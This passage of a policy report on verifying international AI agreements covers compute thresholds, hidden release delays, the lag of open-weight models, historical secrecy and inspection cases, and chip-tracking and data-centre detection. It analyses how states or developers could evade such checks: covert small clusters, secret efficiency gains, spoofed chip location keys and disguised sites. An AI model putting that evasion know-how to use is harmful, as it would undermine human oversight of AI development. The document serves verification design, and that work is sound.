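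Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the reference model. Suppose companies keep building larger transformers with the same partial-activation design that DeepSeek uses. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models would appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, purely because the models were getting bigger, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Negotiators who wanted to lower a threshold each year in line with algorithmic progress would have to agree on a reference model first.

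Neither study covers reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in compute for pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), though reasoning models cost more to run. If efficiency triples yearly, a tenfold gain is about two years' progress in one step. This estimate is an average over the industry, so a monitor cannot use it to work out how far one company's unpublished reinforcement learning is ahead of another's, which would be more useful to know.

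### Discoveries made on eight chips

Restricting compute might slow research as well as training, if discovering new methods takes large experiments. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* with 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

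About half of the 36 needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips, and about half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Eight H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could repeat them in three and a half hours. Repeating the experiments for FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the transformer's central calculation, would take a little over two days on the same chips.

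Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute by this measure, because they are faster ways of getting a mathematically identical answer, so they can be checked without training a whole model. They can still require many chips for a short time. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a method of spreading training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

The forbidden training run in the earlier example occupied 12,000 chips for three months. Eight H100s, by comparison, fit in a single server that draws about ten kilowatts, roughly what a few electric kettles use. No satellite could detect such a server, and its power use would not be noticeable on the electricity bill of any building larger than a house. Universities, banks and hospitals own such servers for ordinary reasons, so an inspector who found one would still have to work out what its owner had been doing with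 it. This is a serious difficulty for any ban on research.

Discoveries that take little compute can still be important. The transformer was among the discoveries on Barnett's list that needed the least compute, yet it accounts for 72% of the gain in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. They argue, however, that an invention whose benefits grow with scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. A covert team with eight chips might therefore discover the next transformer without realising its importance.

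Published methods let a covert developer skip even these experiments. All 36 innovations are in public papers, and Meta and DeepSeek have explained how they combined them. The developer also avoids many of the failed attempts, which would have required more chips and people and might have exposed the project. This is the strongest way that openness makes progress harder to observe, though the same papers help an inspector judge what a given number of chips could produce.

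Barnett's figures have several limits, most of which Barnett acknowledges:

- The papers describe successful experiments. Researchers may have used far more compute on ideas that failed, and on later tests that confirmed an innovation worked in large models.
- Meta and DeepSeek both released their weights and described their methods. Innovations that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept to themselves are missing, and may have taken larger experiments.
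- The list covers only pre-training, and leaves out reinforcement learning.
- Companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations listed for V3.
- Half of the innovations is not half of the progress, because some are worth much more than others.

Researchers would also adapt to a limit by running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones sooner, so past compute use overstates what they need. But experiments are also growing. Among innovations that used significant compute, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of that size would be much easier to find than eight chips, though Barnett notes that it would still be 10 to 100 times smaller than those used for frontier models in 2025.

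Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also concludes that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival states, because those states already have enough chips for this kind of research. The evidence supports these conclusions for methods like the 36 on the list, but it is weaker for current work at the leading companies.

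### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, in three years the same capability will take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 27 times less than today. A developer with an unpublished method that is five times more efficient still will need only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

With the same assumption of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a 90-day run takes about 32,000 chips today, which requires a large industrial site. In three years it will take about 1,200 chips with public methods and about 240, or a few racks, with the secret method.

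The table repeats the calculation with the rates from Gundlach and colleagues (2.1), Barnett (3) and Mertens and colleagues (3.5). The fivefold advantage is invented, but it is small compared with the differences between developers that Mertens and colleagues report.

| Gain in efficiency per year | FLOP needed in three years, public methods | FLOP needed in three years, with a fivefold secret advantage | Time until a legal run is enough, public methods | Time until a legal run is enough, with the secret advantage |
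|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 37 months | 11 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10²³ | 25 months | 8 months |
| 3.5-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²³ | 22 months | 7 months |

Researchers disagree about the yearly rate, but in this example the secret advantage matters more than that disagreement. The threshold lasts 15 months less at the highest rate than at the lowest. A fivefold secret advantage shortens that time by at least 15 months at every rate, and by 26 months at the lowest.

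The parties could lower the threshold every year to keep up with published methods. At a factor of three a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, which is only slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Adding a fivefold margin for secret methods would lower it to about 7 × 10²², which 24 chips running for 90 days would exceed. Each reduction would make enforcement more expensive, and at that level inspectors would have to cover very many organisations, most of them with no interest in frontier AI.

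These calculations assume that gains in efficiency apply equally at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the calculations probably overstate how quickly small clusters become dangerous. They also leave out the compute used to run a finished model, which a limit on training would not count.

### A delay measured in points

Compute measures inputs, so an observer also needs a scale for results to judge how much capability a delay can hide. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Among models without reasoning, the best score had been rising by 6 points a year.

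If scores rise 14 points a year, a company that holds back a finished model for six months hides about 7 points of progress, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Six months is also the reported length of DeepMind's embargo on papers. A three-month delay would hide 3.5 points, which is close to the error in a single measurement, because the 90% range for a typical recent model extends about three points either side of its score.

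A steady delay shifts the public record by a few months but leaves its slope unchanged. Changes in the delay are more misleading. If companies that had been releasing models at once gradually increased the delay to six months over a year, the public would see only six months' progress in that year. The index would rise by 7 points, and progress would appear to have halved. If companies then cut the delay to three months over the next year, the public would see 15 months' progress, or about 17.5 points, and might conclude that AI research had suddenly sped up.

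Seven points on the index are a real difference in test performance, but they do not show whether a hidden model can do an engineer's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### The dispute over a speed-up

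Progress on the index sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards, and linked the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Epoch AI analysed four measures of capability and again found that progress on the index and some of the other measures had sped up with reasoning models.

The debate in 2026 has been over whether progress has sped up further, which might show that AI systems are now accelerating AI research. IFP wrote in August that Anthropic's own testing suggested its Mythos models had set a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent data showed no recent change.

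Both could have been right, because Anthropic was describing its own models and Epoch AI was describing the best model from any company. A company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's best public score rose from 155.9 in mid-April to 162.5 in early June, nearly half a year's normal progress in eight weeks. The record rose by only 3.9 points over the same weeks, because OpenAI already had a model at 158.6, and the record ended close to the existing trend.

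Anthropic also has evidence that Epoch AI lacks, because it can test models before release and use private tests that no developer has had a chance to train for. But Anthropic decides which results to publish, and a reputation for accelerating progress is worth money to it. Epoch AI has less reason to favour either answer but can rate only models with enough public test results.

Independent data then began to show faster progress. On 7 November, Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators thought Anthropic was now progressing twice as fast. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that this was above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. That trend, fitted to models up to June, gives about 168 for early November,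 with a 90% range whose upper end is about 174. If the trend had not changed, a score this high would have had about a one-in-twenty chance. The record had risen by 11.5 points in the five months since Claude Fable 5, about twice the usual rate.

This makes a speed-up more likely than it looked in August, but does not prove it. The calculation uses two scores, each uncertain by about three points, and people noticed the second because it was unusually high. The best new models in July and August had scored below the trend, so part of the jump may have been catching up. Companies may also have changed how long they hold models back, and an outsider who sees only release dates cannot tell a shorter delay from faster research. The dates when training finished would distinguish the two, and an agreement could require companies to report them without revealing anything about methods.

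### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a developer releases a model's weights, a threshold on training compute can no longer stop anyone from having that model's capabilities. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long a government has, after seeing a new capability on sale, before it must assume that everyone can download it.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The gap was 8 points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so the four-month figure looks too short. It is short because the test is generous and counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model's score has to be strictly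 higher, the lag is six months.

Other estimates use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions the public cannot see. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page with figures from June 2026, uses an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
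|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis's index | 2–3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, generous test | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, strict test | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking and other cyber abilities | 6–7 months |

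Private benchmarks are probably the best guide to how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may do this more aggressively than their closed rivals. The lag on private benchmarks is eight to ten months, twice the lag on public ones.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures partly reflect the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Part of this lag may come from differences in chips, and Chinese developers can shorten it by studying published American methods or training on the answers of American models. A government could therefore easily misread the lag as a gap in research ability.

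All of these estimates measure the lag from the day a closed model becomes public. If the company's staff had already been using the model for six months, an open-weight model that matches it eight months after release comes 14 months after they first had it. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low, partly because companies withhold their best models. For a government preparing for misuse, the lag from release is the relevant one, because that is when outsiders can first test the capability. A government worried about a rival's secret lead would have to add the delay before release, which it cannot observe.

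## Historical cases of scientific secrecy and inspection

Governments have had to guess at rivals' unpublished research before, and historians can now check some of those guesses against archives and participants' memories. Nuclear fission, Egypt's undeclared nuclear experiments, Soviet biological weapons and public-key cryptography are useful comparisons for AI, although none is a close match.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1942

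In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, heard that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves, and on 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a French group working on fission.

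In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled writing to Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, the letter was vaguer: Szilard wrote that steps against publication might be necessary and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on them. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March the French announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

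Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia University had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. On 31 March an Austrian émigré, Victor Weisskopf, cabled the French a more definite plan. Authors would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

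Joliot refused in the first week of April. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, attributes his refusal to a letter in the Physical Review that had been sent before all the Americans joined the plan. Weart, who used Joliot's papers, attributes it instead to a news agency's mistaken report that a group in Washington had already found the neutrons. The French also refused because they disliked secrecy in principle, needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees.

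On 22 April 1939 Nature printed a French team's estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). A British physicist then warned his government, and German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart credits the paper with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The episode is the best historical example of open publication helping states start secret programmes.

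In 1940, physicists in the United States began withholding individual papers. In February, Leo Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor. That spring, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the measurement secret but did so when a senior colleague asked. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

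On 15 June 1940, the Physical Review printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists describing the first step towards plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to review papers before publication. (Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, Weart to about the beginning of June.) The committee released harmless papers and circulated the others among a few researchers. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement. According to APS News (2024), the journal's editor sent a batch of withheld papers to be printed only in March 1946.

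German physicists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead, but never had enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians are less sure, because German officials may have known that purer graphite would work and rejected it as too expensive.

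### What Flerov inferred from missing papers

A January 1940 review cited nearly a hundred papers on nuclear fission from the first year after its discovery. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a Soviet lieutenant, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to both Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov that year.

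Flerov was right, but the silence also had a possible innocent explanation, since many American physicists had left nuclear research to work on radar.

Accounts differ on how much Flerov's letter influenced Stalin. In a popular account, Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb*, Stalin summons distinguished scientists and accuses them of negligence. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that the reports increased the Kremlin's interest. Flerov wrote months later, which suggests his letter played a smaller role. Stalin began a small project in late 1942 or early 1943. An archive's introduction to a wartime letter by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, attributes the decision to both intelligence reports and prodding by scientists. An article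 on the website Scientific Russia says that the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

Maslov proposed a Soviet bomb before Flerov did. In February 1941, he urged a military programme in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists.

Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed and roughly what it was for, but not its size, its choice of reactor or how close it was to success. Moscow relied on spies for those details. Even with their reports, the government responded slowly. Kurchatov complained to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory" despite progress in 1943 and 1944.

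### Egypt's published experiments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. According to Arms Control Today, the agency began investigating Egypt after published documents by current and former officials of the country's Atomic Energy Authority indicated nuclear activities that Egypt had not declared. The agency raised the matter in September 2004, carried out several inspections and reported to its board in February 2005.

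*The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists what Egypt had failed to declare, including 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Egyptian scientists had also irradiated uranium and thorium and dissolved the irradiated material in three laboratories. Goldschmidt is a former head of the agency's safeguards department, which carries out its inspections.

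The inspectors could act on what they had read because Egypt's safeguards agreement with the IAEA gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use there. They could visit the laboratories, take samples and compare what they found with Egypt's declarations.

Egypt blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations and said its work was peaceful. That is plausible, because it had no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and a government hiding a weapons programme would be unlikely to let its officials publish the evidence. Goldschmidt saw no reason to conclude that Egypt had deliberately concealed anything. The case is therefore good evidence that reading papers can expose poor record-keeping, but only weak evidence that it would expose a state deliberately hiding its work.

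Egypt began a nationwide search after October 2006 and found more unreported material. In 2007 and 2008, samples from the Inshas nuclear site contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Egypt thought might have arrived on contaminated transport containers. The agency's report for 2008 described the issues of 2005 as no longer outstanding, although the agency had not identified the source of the particles. Goldschmidt complained that the agency had told its board about the later discoveries slowly and incompletely, and in a separate article, *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, asked why it had not reported Egypt to the UN Security Council.

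### How the agency uses scientific literature today

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now reads scientific papers routinely. *Technical Publications As Indicators For Nuclear Fuel Cycle Declarable Activities* (El Gebaly, Schuler et al., 2014) describes how the agency's analysts use papers and patents to judge what technology a state has, see who is working with whom, and check whether the state's declarations are complete. Patents can give the earliest warning because inventors often file them before publishing elsewhere.

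The agency's software does much of the collecting by continuously gathering material from the web, which analysts then review and label (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024, *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*). Analysts also search for papers by keyword, so they can miss a relevant paper that uses different words. The agency has tested software that ranks new documents by relevance and sorts them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. American researchers are working on still earlier warning. *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2024) treats research articles as a source of early signs of proliferation, such as which institutions are influential.

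Analysts can compare the papers with states' own declarations. Under an additional protocol, a supplement to the basic safeguards agreement, states must declare certain fuel-cycle research even if it uses no nuclear material. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Egypt did not have one when Goldschmidt wrote. An AI inspectorate would need a similar list of declared projects to tell whether a paper described research that someone had hidden.

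Fake papers could make this harder. Parada and colleagues warn that people can use generative AI to plant false information in open sources, and *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* extends the concern to scientific literature. The IAEA has experts validate open-source material before combining it with other evidence. Its latest list of priorities, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), includes better tools for processing documents in many languages and for spotting changes in large amounts of data, while its workload is growing and its budget is tight.

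Papers are also no substitute for inspectors' access. The head of the IAEA told its board in June 2026 that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February (IAEA, 2026). A board document records that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year (IAEA, 2026), although they had a legal right to do so throughout.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

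The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its members agreed on confidence-building measures, under which they exchange information to reduce suspicion. *Confidence Building Measures*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, says states should submit their reports by 15 April each year. Under measure C, they report on what the UN calls "encouragement of publication of results of biological research directly related to the Convention".

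The number of states submitting confidence-building reports under the Biological Weapons Convention rose from 30 in 1987 to 71 in 2010, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, but the convention had more than 160 members by then. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2025) still found low participation, doubts about whether the reports were complete and accurate, little analysis of them, and restricted access to many. Because so many states don't submit a report, a missing one is weak evidence of a violation.

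The Soviet Union was already breaking the convention when it agreed to these measures. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, explains in its description of a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the Soviet Union had set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, to manage a secret programme called Ferment. The programme aimed to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. An institute with a civilian cover could publish genuine vaccine research, comply fully with measure C and work on weapons in the next building.

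Outsiders learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from an accident and from people who disclosed it. In 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. According to an occasional paper from the National Defense University, even Biopreparat's scientists knew about parts of the programme only because military colleagues had talked while working or relaxing with them.

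In the late 1960s, the United States ran a deception campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never gave up such weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. A government that exaggerated its secret AI research to discourage a rival would run the same risk.

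Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were still discussing verification half a century after it came into force. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of seven subjects for the group to address.

### Cryptography

Intelligence agencies do not normally publish their research, so outsiders can infer nothing from a lack of publications. Public-key cryptography is a clear example. It lets a person publish a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, while keeping the decryption key private. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

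Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea in the United States in 1976. The next year, three researchers at MIT described the RSA method, which is very close to Cocks's. GCHQ's lead had lasted about four years, but it did not reveal its discoveries until December 1997. A foreign agency looking for signs of the breakthrough would have found no missing papers, unusual purchases or new buildings, since Cocks needed less than a day and no equipment. GCHQ also made little use of the discovery, so having a secret lead did not guarantee a practical advantage.

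Secret knowledge can also be built into a public product. In the 1970s IBM designed an encryption standard, DES, with help from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Outsiders could examine the finished design but were not told the reasons for some of the design choices. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way of attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's Don Coppersmith later confirmed that the designers of DES had known about the attack since 1974 and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. The design had been public for 15 years, but outsiders could not recognise the evidence of this knowledge in it until they had rediscovered the attack. Researchers who examine an open-weight AI model may similarly fail to recognise evidence of unpublished methods.

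The NSA also tried to influence what academics published. In 1978 the US government issued a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a voluntary system for reviewing manuscripts, and in 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended one. Authors could choose to send manuscripts to the NSA and could still publish them if it objected. Davida, a member of the group, dissented and argued that even voluntary review was unnecessary and would harm research.

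The NSA asked for few changes, and many researchers did not send it their papers. In 1989 it objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Breit had persuaded a small group of physicists who feared Hitler, whereas the NSA was dealing with a growing international field that had commercial customers and no common enemy. The NSA did get an early look at some academic work, much as the US government did in 2026 when AI companies reported their cryptographic findings, but foreign governments gained nothing from either arrangement.

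### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | Habit of publishing | Physical trace | Legal right to follow up | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Strong until 1940 | Large plants, from 1943 | None | About three years from Flerov's letter to the first bomb test |
| Egypt | Officials published the work | Uranium, thorium and particles | Safeguards agreement | Years, since Egypt had no enrichment or reprocessing plant |
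| Soviet biological weapons | Civilian science only | Slight, apart from accidents | Only a complaint to the Security Council | Nearly two decades before Moscow admitted it |
| Public-key cryptography | None at GCHQ | None | None | About four years before outsiders caught up |
| Frontier AI | Strong in universities, weaker at leading companies | Chips and electricity, but not methods | No international right | Often months |

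Flerov's method would work poorly on today's AI companies, because when a well-known AI researcher stops publishing, the most likely explanation is that they changed jobs. However, rivals can buy access to a company's released models and test them, which gives them a source of information that Flerov lacked.

Physical evidence is also less useful in AI. Inspectors at Inshas did not know when or how the enriched uranium particles they found had got there, but the particles were worth investigating because Egypt had not accounted for them. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same afterwards as one that has served customers. To tell them apart, an inspector would need reliable records of what each chip had done.

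The largest difference between nuclear and AI inspection may be the time available to inspectors. The IAEA estimates how long each state would need to obtain material for a bomb, and its shortest category, "near term", covers anything up to two years. About five months passed between the agency's first question to Egypt and its first report on the case. In the five months before November 2026, the best public AI models improved by more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An AI inspectorate working at the IAEA's pace would often investigate models that their developers had already replaced.

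The historical record also understates how well secrecy works, because the well-documented cases are those in which secrecy eventually failed or those keeping the secret chose to reveal it. Suppose states ran ten secret programmes, and four were exposed after five years while six never were. A historian would find only the four and might conclude that such secrets last about five years. Even now, the Soviet case is only partly documented. Zilinskas noted in 2005 that scientists' testimony covered only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme, and that the larger part, run by the Ministry of Defence, remained unknown to outsiders.

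## Designs for checking chips and data centres

When Egypt's declarations left out some of its uranium, inspectors could take samples. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, and most designs for verifying an AI agreement start with them rather than with papers. Chips are harder to hide than a discovery because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones, which need a building, draw power and give off heat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), a report led from Oxford University, builds its main designs around chips for this reason.

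Few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, notes that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A state that wanted a secret supply of chips would have to build a factory larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

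Four studies set out most of the designs. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) looked at how inspectors work in fields such as nuclear security and sorted ten methods by the cooperation they require. Five need no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips, need chip makers to change their products.

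*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works backwards from three things a government might want to know: where the chips are, that known chips are not doing a large training run, and that a model evaluation is authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. Each layer is meant to be sufficient on its own if fully built. The scheme covers only operations that use thousands of high-end chips for months.

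Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification harder. They assumed that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They still concluded that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable.

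| Check | Evidence it produces | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | How many exist, who bought them, where they should be | What anyone uses them for |
| Searching for undeclared sites | Buildings and power loads that look like data centres | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Inspecting declared sites | Number, type and condition of the chips | The methods in use and the abilities of the models |
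| Classifying workloads | Whether chips are training a model, running one or idle | Which model, and how efficient the method is |
| Re-running workloads | Whether the declared computation took place | Usually the method, which the design keeps private |
| Authenticating an evaluation | That a particular model got a particular score | Abilities the test missed, and other models |

### Counting the chips

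Under a chip-accounting scheme, the factory reports an identifier for each new chip, a registry records every sale, and inspectors confirm that the chip has reached a site they monitor. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking a factory's figures against its floor space and its number of lithography machines, which limit how many chips it can produce.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million (78%) to the company that owns them, but it has located the buildings for only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million with no named owner, it attributes about 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

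Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough, because companies rent them out. According to IFP, the White House asserts that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A registry of owners would have shown the correct location of those chips, but not that China was benefiting from them.

Inspectors can count registered chips and leave cameras behind to make sure the chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately. A less intrusive method has each chip answer signals from servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

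The reply proves only where the chip's secret key is. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state able to extract the key could send the reply from somewhere else. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has developed a location tool for chips at cloud companies outside the United States but has given no start date. It also reports that the think tank CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

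*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents export controls as a chance to try out verification tools before an international agreement needs them. It describes remote video inspections of data centres as relatively established and locating chips by signal delay as novel. Export controls would be a weaker test than a treaty, though, because smugglers have fewer resources than a government that wants to cheat.

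### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Chip accounting works best for chips that have not yet left the factory. Governments also need a way to find hidden data centres that may hold chips already in circulation.

Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which would look odd on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A 100-chip facility fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

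Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 chips, based on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. One open study with four small sites is weak evidence on which to base a treaty, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. But the limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide data centres. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

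Power records are less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, which distinguishes them from offices but not from cryptocurrency mines, cold stores or some factories. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. An intelligence agency could examine that many one by one, but the same estimate puts the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power.

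Wasil and colleagues note that a state can also disguise a site's heat or power supply, and that no single method reliably overcomes this. Customs and financial records may reveal purchases that satellite images cannot. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to combine such sources and track foreign chips much as they track fissile material. But according to Harack and colleagues, these one-sided methods reveal only general facts about another state's activities, such as its investment in chips and power. A government needs the other side's cooperation to find out what the chips compute.

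### Going inside

Inspectors who enter a declared data centre can compare the chips' identifiers with the registry, look for tampering and check that the site's total computing power is within the agreed limit. Wasil and colleagues draw on two precedents from nuclear arms control, the IAEA's tamper-evident seals and the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which provided for 18 inspections a year.

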